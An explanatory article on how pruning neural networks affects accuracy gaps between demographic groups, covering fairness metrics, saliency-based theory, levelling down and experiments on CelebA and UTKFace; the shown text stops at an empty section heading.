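# Pruning neural networks to reduce disparities between groups

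## What pruning is and how a gap between groups is measured

Neural network pruning is the removal of parameters from a network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. The technique dates from the late 1980s, and interest in it grew sharply in the 2010s with the rise of deep networks (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020, *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*). Since about 2019, researchers have also studied how pruning affects the people a network makes predictions about. A network that classifies faces or diagnoses skin disease often works better for one demographic group than for another, and pruning can widen or narrow that gap. Some researchers have proposed using pruning to narrow it. Whether this works depends largely on what they remove from the network and how they measure the gap.

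### How pruning works

Most of the evidence concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier might, for example, label a photograph of a mole "benign" or "malignant". The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has over 23 million parameters. Training starts from random parameter values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on labelled examples.

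In the notation of Blalock and colleagues, a network with input x and parameters W is f(x; W), and pruning turns it into

f(x; M ⊙ W′)

where M, the mask, is a list of ones and zeros as long as the list of parameters. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask deletes the parameter in that position. The prime on W′ allows for the surviving parameters to have changed as well. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask: at 90% sparsity, one parameter in ten remains. Nearly all the methods in the 81 papers that they reviewed derive from a single procedure:

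1. Train the full network, the dense model, until its loss stops falling.
2. Give every parameter a score for its importance.
3. Remove the parameters with the lowest scores.
4. Train the remaining parameters further, to recover lost accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network reaches the target sparsity.

One common schedule removes 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so ten rounds leave about 11% of the original network. Other schedules prune all the chosen weights at once. *Formal Algorithms for Model Efficiency* (2025) marks the fourth step as optional, which matters a great deal here.

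Pruning methods differ in the smallest unit they remove. Removing single weights leaves a network of the original shape with zeros scattered through it, which gains little speed on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole components, which may be channels (the feature maps that an image network computes in a layer), attention heads (the parallel units with which a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, relates the parts of its input to one another), or entire layers. A network can still work after losing a layer because skip connections add a layer's output f(x) to its input x, so the next layer receives x + f(x). If f is deleted, x still passes through, as *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) explains. Some patterns are intermediate, such as 2:4 sparsity, which requires at least two zeros in every four consecutive weights and which some graphics processors can exploit.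 For the same share of parameters removed, finer removal preserves more of the unpruned model's performance and coarser removal saves more time and memory, according to *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

The other large difference between pruning methods is how they score weights. Magnitude pruning, the simplest, keeps a weight w if |w| ≥ a, where a is a chosen threshold, and removes it otherwise. It assumes that small weights have the least influence on the output (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*). This assumption can fail because a small weight on a large input may matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero. Wanda, a method for language models, therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its typical input. A more direct score is saliency, an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the parameter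 were zero, often computed from the second derivative of the loss.

A weight's magnitude is the same for every group, but its saliency depends on the examples used to calculate the loss, so anyone who knows which group each example belongs to can calculate saliency separately for each group. Several forms of fairness-guided pruning, which chooses what to remove in order to narrow a gap between groups, build on this. Ordinary pruning ignores group membership and aims only to keep overall performance.

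Data pruning drops examples from a training set, and token pruning drops parts of an input while the network processes it. Neither removes parameters from the network.

### Pruning alone and pruning with retraining

Pruning alone means removing parameters without any training afterwards. *FairPrune* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) prunes a trained classifier of skin disease "without further finetuning", so any change in the gap between groups is due to the removal of parameters.

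Most pruning involves retraining, because a network commonly loses some or even all of its predictive power immediately after magnitude pruning (*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining*, 2021). But retraining is a second intervention, with its own data, length and objective, and it can be very large. Xu and colleagues remove half or more of a language model with 8 billion parameters, then use the remaining weights as the starting point for training a small model on as many as 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). A gap measured after that much training reflects the new training as well as the mask.

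A measurement taken before retraining also doesn't settle what will happen after it. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that choosing what to remove by the immediate change in loss assumes that accuracy just after removal predicts accuracy after retraining. Choosing by the immediate change in a gap requires the same assumption about gaps, and there is no obvious reason to think it holds. A mask that narrows a gap on removal could lose that benefit when retraining changes the remaining weights.

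Some cases do not fit neatly into either category. Some methods for language models correct the remaining weights by calculation, without further training. When pruning happens during training, the effect of removing weights cannot be observed by itself. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) mostly prune during training, starting from random weights and beginning to remove the smallest after ten passes through the training data.

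### Measures of a gap

In an invented example, a dense model screens 200 people from each of two groups, A and B, for a disease. In each group, 100 people are ill and 100 are healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people whom the model flags | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Healthy people whom the model flags | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 180 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

Group A is the better-served group. Accuracy (Acc) is the share of correct predictions, 90% for A and 75% for B, and

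accuracy gap = |Acc(A) − Acc(B)| = 15 percentage points.

A missed illness and a false alarm count the same in this figure, though they rarely matter equally to the patient. Two further rates keep them apart. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ill people whom the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people whom it flags. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, built two conditions on these rates. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A perfectly accurate model meets both, which is not so for demographic parity, the older requirement that a model give positive predictions equally often in each group. Later researchers measure how far a model departs from the two conditions:

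equal opportunity gap = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = |90 − 70| = 20 points

equalized odds gap = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| + |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = 20 + 10 = 30 points

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) give the second formula in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. Wu and colleagues instead add the two differences before taking the absolute value. In the example the differences are +20 and −10, so for the category "ill" their version gives 10 points instead of 30. The model misses more of group B's illnesses and also raises more false alarms about its healthy members, but in this version the second difference cancels part of the first. Figures for "equalized odds" from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

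Worst-group accuracy drops the comparison and reports how the model does where it does worst:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of Acc(A), Acc(B), … = 75%.

This measure depends on how groups are defined. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form groups by combining an attribute with the correct label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, one of their groups is blond men, who are rare in the training data. A standard classifier of hair colour was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% of the time on its worst group. Split this way, the screening example has four groups, and the worst is the ill members of B, at 70%.

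Bias amplification answers a different question: whether a model exaggerates a link between group and label that already exists in the data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced it with the example of cooking. Women made up about 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% of those in the model's predictions, an amplification of 18 points. Iofinova and colleagues use a variant that takes the true labels of the test data as its baseline. For a group positively correlated with the label,

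bias amplification = (group's share of predicted positives) − (group's share of true positives).

In the screening example, illness is equally common in both groups, so there is no correlation to amplify and the measure does not apply, even though the accuracy gap is 15 points. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) describe other faults in the 2017 version in *Directional Bias Amplification*. It uses the model's predictions of both gender and activity, so it mixes errors in one with errors in the other. When they shifted the cut-off score at which the model labelled a person a man, measured amplification on one dataset fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The variant used for pruned models takes group membership from human annotations, which avoids mixing the two kinds of error. Cut-offs remain a concern for all the measures based on yes-or-no predictions, because pruning may change a gap simply by raising or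 lowering the model's scores, and moving the cut-off could have changed the gap just as well.

All of these figures are noisy. With 100 ill people in each group, the equal opportunity gap of 20 points has a standard error of about 5.5 points from sampling alone. Retraining the same model from a different random start adds more noise, and Wang and Russakovsky report that this appears to affect fairness measures more than accuracy. A narrowing of two or three points in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

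### Three ways for a gap to shrink

Now suppose that someone prunes the screening model. The table gives three possible results, each with the same 200 people per group.

| | Ill people flagged, A / B | Healthy people flagged, A / B | Accuracy, A / B | Accuracy gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 90 / 70 | 10 / 20 | 90% / 75% | 15 | 20 | 30 | 75% |
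| B gains | 90 / 82 | 10 / 12 | 90% / 85% | 5 | 8 | 10 | 85% |
| A loses | 78 / 70 | 18 / 20 | 80% / 75% | 5 | 8 | 10 | 75% |
| Both lose, A more | 68 / 60 | 28 / 30 | 70% / 65% | 5 | 8 | 10 | 65% |

The three gap measures improve by the same amount in every case. In the first case, pruning helps the people the dense model served badly. In the second it helps nobody, and in the third the model misses ten more illnesses in group B than it did before pruning.

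Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The second case is a plain example, and the third is more extreme. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and underestimates Black patients' risk. Its designers can first reclassify some doubtful Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains and they cannot raise detection among Black patients further without unacceptable downsides, they can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Detection rates then match, but more cancers go undetected and no Black patient is better off. Levelling down does not include trades in which one group's loss helps the other. Accuracies of 86% and 81% in the screening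 example would be such a trade. They would also leave a gap of 5 points, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the trade is worth making.

Pruning is especially prone to this problem because removing parameters usually lowers accuracy. If enough are removed, the screening model will give everyone the same answer. It is then right about half the people in each group, and the accuracy, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are all zero. A gap will therefore close at some high sparsity whether or not the method has any merit, although it may widen first. Zietlow and colleagues found that fairness methods in computer vision lowered accuracy for every group, and they recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-performing group. That exposes the third case but only partly exposes the second, because worst-group accuracy stays at 75% and does not reflect group A's ten-point loss.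 The safest practice is to report each group's figures before and after pruning.

### Fairer than the dense model, or than another pruned model

A smaller gap than "before" can mean smaller than in the dense model that was pruned, or smaller than in a model pruned by another method. Suppose that ordinary pruning takes the screening model to accuracies of 80% and 55%, a gap of 25 points, while a fairness-guided method at the same sparsity reaches 80% and 62%, a gap of 18. Ordinary pruning added 10 points to the dense model's gap of 15, and the guided method added 3. The guided method can accurately be described as cutting the disparity due to pruning by 70%, but group B would still have had higher accuracy, and a smaller gap with group A, without any pruning.

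Published claims often take this second form. Lin, Kim and Joo (2022), in *FairGRAPE*, report reducing "the disparity in performance degradation" by up to 90% compared with other pruning algorithms. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, are explicit about their choice. For each group g they measure the loss of accuracy from dense to pruned model,

Δ(g) = Acc of the dense model on g − Acc of the pruned model on g,

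and count as disparity the difference between the largest and the smallest of these losses. Since dense models often serve groups unequally to begin with, they say, they do not try to equalize accuracy across groups. A pruned model with accuracies of 87% and 72% would get a perfect score from them with the original gap of 15 points intact. All three outcomes in the table above, including the one in which group B gains and nobody loses, would show a disparity of 10 points.

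That is a sensible measure for someone who has to prune anyway, for instance to fit a model onto a phone, and wants to avoid further harm to any one group. But it cannot show that pruning reduces an existing gap. That requires a comparison with the dense model. If the pruned model was retrained, the dense model needs the same additional training on the same data, because that training could have narrowed the gap without pruning.

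## Why removing parameters affects groups unequally

Setting a weight to zero changes a network's outputs for everyone, but it can raise the loss on one group while barely changing, or even lowering, the loss on another. The usual explanation uses a method from calculus that engineers have used since 1989 to choose which weights to remove. Applied to each group separately, the method estimates how much pruning would raise that group's loss.

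### The change in a group's loss

Take a single weight with value w and hold every other parameter fixed. As the weight moves, the average loss on the members of a group a traces a curve. Two numbers describe the curve near w. The slope, g(a), is the rate at which the group's loss rises as the weight increases. The second derivative, h(a), is the rate at which the slope itself changes, so it measures curvature. If the weight moves by a small amount d, the Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a curve near a point, gives

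change in loss ≈ g(a) × d + ½ × h(a) × d²

Pruning moves the weight from w to zero, so d = −w and

change in loss ≈ −g(a) × w + ½ × h(a) × w²

The slope term can be positive or negative, while the curvature term is positive wherever the loss curves upwards, as it does at the bottom of a valley.

In a network with many weights, the slopes form a list, the gradient, and the second derivatives form a square table, the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights. When pruning removes several weights at once, the expansion adds up the slope and curvature terms for each removed weight, a cross term for each pair of them, and a remainder that is negligible only if the total change is small. Cross terms matter when two weights do the same job. Removing either one raises the loss only a little while the other remains, but removing both may raise it a lot.

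Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, turned this expansion into a pruning method. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss would have given every weight's exact saliency but taken too long, so they estimated it with three simplifications. They ignored the cross terms, because even their small network of 2,578 parameters had a Hessian with about 6.5 million entries. They ignored the remainder. They also ignored the slope term, on the grounds that training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. This leaves

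saliency = ½ × h × w²

By this formula, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight because it is smaller, even though removing the second would, by this estimate, raise the loss less. In a network that classified handwritten digits, deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights did.

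The reason for ignoring the slope does not carry over to groups. At a minimum, the slope of the loss on the whole training set is zero, but this slope is an average over the groups, and it can be zero because theirs cancel out. Suppose that group A makes up 80% of the training data and group B 20%, and consider a single weight with these invented values:

| | Group A | Group B | Whole training set |
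|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Curvature | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Change in loss on removal, if w = 0.5 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| Change in loss on removal, if w = −0.5 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.07 |

For group B and w = 0.5, for example, the slope term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the curvature term is ½ × 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. The overall saliency is 0.07 for both weights, so a method that aims only to preserve overall performance would treat them alike, even though removing one considerably harms group B and removing the other helps it.

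Recent methods for fair compression still often omit the slope term. *FairLRF* (2025) drops it because the trained model should be near a minimum. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) gives the full expansion for each group, including the remainder, but then scores weights by the curvature term alone. The assumption that the model is near a minimum is doubtful even for the training set as a whole. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that common techniques such as early stopping halt training before it converges, and they recommend keeping the slope term.

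### A bound on the harm to each group

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, used the expansion to explain why pruning harms some groups more than others. They define the excessive loss of a group as

R(a) = loss of the pruned model on group a − loss of the dense model on group a

and their Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on it:

R(a) ≤ ‖g(a)‖ × D + ½ × λ(a) × D² + terms of order D³

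D is the distance between the dense and the pruned parameters, which without retraining is the square root of the sum of the squares of the removed weights. ‖g(a)‖ is the length of the group's gradient, and λ(a) is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Tran and colleagues get the ceiling by replacing the slope term with the largest value it could take for a gradient of that length, and doing the same for the curvature term. D is the same for every group, so differences between the ceilings come from the gradients and the Hessians.

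In the example above D is 0.5. Leaving out the terms of order D³, the ceilings are

group A: 0.1 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10

group B: 0.4 × 0.5 + ½ × 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.35

If pruning removed enough weights to double D while the gradient lengths and eigenvalues stayed the same, the ceilings would rise to 0.30 and 1.00. Heavier pruning therefore raises both ceilings and moves them further apart.

Group B's larger gradient is no accident of the example. Proposition 1 concerns a dataset with two groups and a network at a minimum of the training loss, where

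share of A × g(A) + share of B × g(B) = 0

The two gradients must point in opposite directions, and B's must be longer by the ratio of the group sizes, here 80/20 = 4. A small group has little weight in the average, so training converges while that group's loss still has a steep slope. Tran and colleagues also show that a group's gradient can be large only if the network makes large errors on that group or its outputs for that group are very sensitive to the parameters, which links large gradients to low accuracy.

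Their Theorem 2 concerns the Hessian of a classifier with two possible answers. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to "yes" for a given person, y the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and z the raw score from which the network computes p. Then

λ(a) ≤ average over group a of [ p(1 − p) × ‖∇z‖² + |p − y| × κ ]

where ‖∇z‖ measures how strongly the score responds to small changes in the parameters, and κ is the score's own largest curvature. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and below 0.01 when p is 0.99. It is therefore largest for people near the decision boundary, the point at which the classifier switches from one answer to the other. The factor |p − y| is the error, which is large for confident mistakes. A group that the network classifies correctly and confidently will tend to have a flat loss and a low ceiling.

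### The experiment on faces

UTKFace contains over 20,000 face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, to predict the ethnicity label. They removed between 10% and 90% of the parameters, smallest first, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. White faces made up 42% of the data, and the "Others" category made up 7%.

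The dense model was accurate on White faces, which had a small gradient, and much less accurate on the Others category, which had a large one. As sparsity rose, accuracy for White faces held steady and then increased at the highest levels, while accuracy for Others fell sharply. Across the five ethnic categories, accuracy was also lower where Hessian eigenvalues were larger. Accuracy gaps by ethnicity and gender widened similarly on VGG-19, a much larger network.

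These results fit the theory, but the experiment cannot separate the proposed causes. Size, accuracy, gradient and curvature varied together across only five groups. Ethnicity also both defined the groups and was the label the network had to predict. A pruned network that answered "White" more often would do better on White faces and worse on every other group, regardless of their gradients. Lin and colleagues excluded the "Others" category from their experiments as ambiguous, and Hashemizadeh and colleagues found that ordinary pruning with retraining caused little disparity on UTKFace when this category was excluded. Some of the harm may therefore come from the category being poorly defined rather than small.

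Tran and colleagues also tested whether group size affects gradients by repeating one group's examples 5, 10 or 20 times in the training data. Men at first had a larger gradient than women, but a smaller one once their photographs had been repeated enough times. The same happened with nine age bands. This is good evidence that group size affects gradients, even with more than two groups, though the experiment does not show how much gradients affect the harm from pruning.

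### What the bound leaves open

The actual harm to a group can be well below its ceiling, and there may be none. In the worked example, the ceilings are 0.10 and 0.35 whether the weight is 0.5 or −0.5. In one case group B's loss rises by the full 0.35, and in the other it falls by 0.05 while group A is harmed. In a real network the ceiling may be far from the actual change, because the slope term reaches its maximum only if the removed weights line up exactly with the group's gradient. With millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the slope term close to zero. Heavier pruning provably raises the ceiling but does not necessarily do more harm, since accuracy for White faces went up.

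Closeness to the decision boundary is just as ambiguous, because a group with many members near it should see more answers change in both directions. A small change can turn a correct answer with p = 0.55 into an error, or an error with p = 0.45 into a correct answer, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Loss can also rise without any change in accuracy. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.70, a person's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.36, but the answer remains correct.

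The theory measures unfairness as the largest difference in R(a) between any two groups. Like the accuracy measure of Hashemizadeh and colleagues, it does not distinguish a widening gap from a narrowing one. Removing the weight of −0.5 counts as a violation of 0.15 even if group B was worse served and the gap shrinks.

The expansion is also a local approximation, accurate only for small changes, and removing 90% of a network's parameters is a large one. Le Cun and colleagues found that the predicted loss matched the actual loss until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters, after which the neglected cross terms and higher-order terms became important. Laurent and colleagues found that pruning in many small steps, with a new estimate at each, preserved the loss far better than pruning in a few large ones, but that preserving the loss better did not necessarily lead to a better network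 after retraining.

Proposition 1 is exact, but it holds only under narrow conditions. With three or more groups, the weighted gradients must still add up to zero, but a smaller group need not have a larger gradient. For example, if three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, gradients of 0.3, −0.5 and 0 satisfy the condition, and the smallest group's gradient is zero. UTKFace has five ethnic categories, so this applies there. Tran and colleagues also trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which makes training converge where the gradient of the loss on the data balances that of the penalty, rather than where it is zero. Their penalty was weak, so the remaining gradient is tiny for any one weight, but it can add up over millions of weights.

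Group size cannot be the whole explanation. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) pruned networks trained on four standard image datasets whose classes are equally or almost equally common. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and removed between 50% and 98% of the parameters. After heavy pruning, the classes on which the unpruned network did worse than average fell further behind relative to the network's overall accuracy. Something other than rarity must have caused this, such as how hard the classes are to tell apart. Theorem 2 could be consistent with this result, since a class can lie close to the decision boundary without being rare.

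Despite these gaps, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still cites Tran and colleagues' explanation, which is based on gradients and distance to the decision boundary. But it describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question, with an answer that varies by method, domain and demographic attribute.

### A penalty for unequal losses

If unequal gradients and Hessians cause the disparity, making them equal should reduce it. Tran and colleagues first wrote this as a constraint on training, but it required calculating every group's Hessian at every step. They then proposed a simpler constraint, that each group's loss equal the overall loss, which made training more than ten times faster. They reasoned that groups with similar losses tend to have similar gradients and Hessians. The method adds a penalty to the training loss for each group whose loss differs from the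 overall loss, and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. They applied the penalty before pruning, after it, or both.

The clearest figures come from a small network that predicted ethnicity on UTKFace, with people grouped by age band. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across the age bands.

| Parameters removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
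| Accuracy without the penalty | 54.6% | 54.5% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy with the penalty after pruning | 53.8% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Gap without the penalty | 17.9 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Gap with the penalty after pruning | 17.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 5.0 |

At 90% sparsity, the penalty cut the gap from 13.4 points to 5, but overall accuracy fell by almost nine points. Without figures for each age band, it is unclear whether accuracy improved for the worst-served band or only fell for the others. At lower sparsity the effect was small, and at 70% the gap was slightly larger with the penalty than without it. Without the penalty, the gap narrowed as pruning became heavier, which is also hard to reconcile with the theory.

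Hashemizadeh and colleagues later tested an improved version of the penalty, with steadier estimates of each group's loss. They used MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, to predict ethnicity on UTKFace. These are the accuracies at 92.5% sparsity after retraining, averaged over five runs:

| | White, training data | Others, training data | White, new data | Others, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
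| Dense model | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90.6% | 29.2% |
| Pruned, ordinary retraining | 96.8% | 69.4% | 86.3% | 28.5% |
| Pruned, with the penalty | 95.9% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 30.9% |

On the training data, the penalty recovered nearly half of what the Others group had lost. On new photographs, the group had lost almost nothing because the dense model already misclassified most of it. The penalty's gain over the dense model's 29.2% accuracy for the group is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap on new photographs shrank from 61 points to 58 with ordinary retraining and 54 with the penalty, mainly because accuracy for White faces fell.

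The training figures also show a limit of the theory. The dense model classified almost every training photograph correctly in both groups. By Tran and colleagues' reasoning, small errors and confident answers should mean small gradients and flat losses, so pruning should do little harm to either group. Others nevertheless lost 30 points. The more likely cause, which a local expansion leaves out, is that retraining with so few parameters may fit the common cases but not the rare ones.

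### When pruning would narrow the gap

If group B is worse served, the gap in loss shrinks when R(B) is smaller than R(A), as long as the change is not so large that A becomes the worse-served group. Under the expansion, this can happen in two different ways.

One is for group B's own loss to fall. Ignoring cross terms, removing a weight lowers B's loss when

g(B) × w > ½ × h(B) × w²

Removing a weight helps B only if moving it toward zero would lower B's loss and B's slope is steep enough to outweigh the curvature. At a minimum of the training loss, such a weight stays away from zero because its value helps people outside B. Plausible candidates are weights that carry a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. With two groups, lowering B's loss through the slope term raises A's, since the slope terms cancel in the average. In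 the 80/20 example, each reduction of 0.04 in B's loss from this term adds 0.01 to A's. Because a small group has a large gradient, its members have more to gain from the right removal as well as more to lose from the wrong one. Tran and colleagues do not pursue this hopeful implication of Proposition 1.

The other way is levelling down, where group A loses more than group B. When the curvatures are positive, methods that score weights by curvature alone, as FairPrune does, can target only this outcome, because every removal appears to harm both groups. Group B may still gain in practice, but the score can't be used to predict whether it will.

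Gaps sometimes narrow under ordinary pruning. Good and colleagues found that moderate pruning brought the weaker classes closer to the network's overall accuracy. They measured each class's distance from overall accuracy as a fraction of that accuracy, so a drop in overall accuracy alone would have made the gaps look wider. But their networks had been retrained, which may explain part of the improvement.

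Neither a group's size nor its accuracy determines the sign of its slope term, so neither can predict which way a gap will move. To check a finished mask, one can set the chosen weights to zero and run the network once over each group's data. This gives the exact value of R(a) for every group before retraining, including its sign, so the bound isn't needed. Le Cun and colleagues needed an approximation because they had thousands of weights to rank one by one.

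## Experiments with ordinary pruning of image classifiers

Theory does not settle whether pruning will widen or narrow a gap between groups, so researchers have to measure it. They published most of their experiments between 2020 and 2023, usually applying magnitude pruning to networks that classify photographs of faces. Their conclusions conflict, largely because they trained their models differently and used different measures.

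### Blond hair in CelebA

The best-known result comes from *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, in which Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 to label CelebA portraits as blond or not blond. They removed the smallest weights during training, in rounds 500 steps apart, and ended with sparsities between 30% and 99%. To separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs, they trained 30 models at each level, although the error rates for men and women are averages over only ten models. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%.

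Overall accuracy fell only slightly at first, from 94.73% for the dense models to 94.07% at 90% sparsity and 93.39% at 95%, then dropped to 90.98% at 99%. But at 95% sparsity, the false positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the model labels blond) was 49.54% higher than in the dense models for men and only 6.32% higher for women. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes" to preserve overall performance.

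The false positive rate for men rose from 0.93% to 1.39%, which is a large relative increase but a change of less than half a percentage point. The rate of false negatives, where the model misses a blond person, had a larger relative increase for women (40%) than for men (8%). The table gives the same results in absolute terms. Hooker and colleagues do not report the gaps, which are calculated here from the published rates.

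| | Women, dense | Women, 95% sparsity | Men, dense | Men, 95% sparsity | Gap, dense | Gap, 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 7.15% | 8.92% | 2.37% | 2.95% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| False positive rate | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.93% | 1.39% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| False negative rate | 19.09% | 26.78% | 62.65% | 67.92% | 43.6 | 41.1 |

Error, false positive and false negative rates all rose for both men and women. The error gap grew by 1.2 points, to the disadvantage of women. The other two gaps shrank slightly, but only because the rate rose more for the group that had the lower one, which was men for false positives and women for false negatives. The equalized odds gap, which is the sum of these two gaps, fell from 46.8 to 44.1 points, so pruning made the models fairer by that measure.

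The error gap could grow while the other two shrank because blond hair is much more common among the women. The rates imply that about 20% of the women in the test photographs are blond, compared with about 2% of the men, so extra misses among blond people add much more to the women's error rate. Because so few of the men are blond, their false negative rate depends on very few photographs, and the narrowing of 2.4 points in that row is weak evidence.

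*Compress and Compare* (2024), which presents a tool for inspecting compressed models, repeats the experiment on a small scale. At 99% sparsity, the pruned model made 145.5% more errors on men than the dense model and 64.9% more on women. It made 96.5% more on older people and 72.3% more on younger ones. These increases are again relative. If the dense model had the same error rates as Hooker and colleagues' model, the error rate would have risen from 2.4% to 5.8% for men and from 7.2% to 11.8% for women, which is still a larger rise for women in percentage points.

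### Photographs that change label

Measuring error rates by group requires a record of each person's group, which many datasets lack. Hooker and colleagues therefore looked for individual photographs that pruned and dense models label differently, which they call compression-identified exemplars. A photograph qualifies if the most common label among the 30 dense models differs from the most common label among the 30 pruned ones. Suppose 22 dense models label a portrait blond and 8 do not, while 13 pruned models label it blond and 17 do not. The portrait is an exemplar because the majority label has changed. A second version scores every photograph by adding up the differences in the counts, here |22 − 13| + |8 − 17| = 18, so an auditor can inspect as many of the highest-scoring photographs as time allows.

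The number of photographs whose majority label changed rose from 555 at 30% sparsity to 3,229 at 90% and 8,754 at 99%. Accuracy on these photographs was between 40% and 53%, depending on sparsity, compared with over 90% on the whole test set. Attributes that are rare in the training data were over-represented among them.

This over-representation does not show that pruning harmed the people with those attributes. With only two possible labels, either the majority of the dense models or the majority of the pruned models must be right, so a change of label can correct an error as well as introduce one. At 30% sparsity, hundreds of labels changed while overall accuracy stayed the same. Iofinova and colleagues later found that exemplars are mostly photographs about which the dense model was already uncertain, giving a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, as one would expect near the decision boundary.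 An auditor can therefore find many likely exemplars with a single dense model instead of training dozens.

### Forty attributes at once

Iofinova and colleagues also used CelebA and ResNet-18 in 2023 and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their main models predicted all 40 of the dataset's attributes together, including hair colour, face shape and whether the person is smiling. They trained each model from five random starts and measured bias amplification, the extent to which a model exaggerates the link between a group and a label. The table shows averages over the attributes. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

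| Sparsity | 0% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Bias amplification by gender, in points | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Bias amplification by age, in points | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Calibration error | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

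Accuracy rose with pruning, and bias amplification changed little up to about 90% sparsity. Bias amplification rose clearly beyond 95% sparsity, and at 99.5% sparsity, amplification by gender was more than twice that of the dense models. Calibration improved because the dense models were overconfident. The share of uncertain predictions doubled from 14% to 28%, which better matched the models' actual accuracy. This improvement is an average over everyone and doesn't measure differences between groups.

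The averages also hide large differences between attributes. Amplification by gender for "Oval Face" rose from 4.2 points to 17.0 at the highest sparsity, and for "Big Nose" from 3.3 to 12.1, but for blond hair it rose only from 2.4 to 3.6. One possible reason is that researchers usually crop CelebA portraits tightly around the face. This often cuts out neckties, so the network has to predict them from what kind of person usually wears one. When Iofinova and colleagues used uncropped photographs, the amplification for neckties at 99.5% sparsity fell from 8.7 points to 3.1.

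Part of the effect came from the cut-off at which a model applies a label. The dense models predicted the rarer value of an attribute about 90% as often as it occurred, and the sparsest models about 81% as often. Iofinova and colleagues reset the cut-off for each attribute so that the models predicted it at the right overall frequency, without using group information. Up to 90% sparsity, this nearly eliminated bias amplification, including the amplification already present in the dense models. At 99.5% sparsity, they also tried replacing the 5% of predictions about which the dense model was least certain with correct labels, which cut average amplification by 23%.

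### Why the two CelebA studies differ

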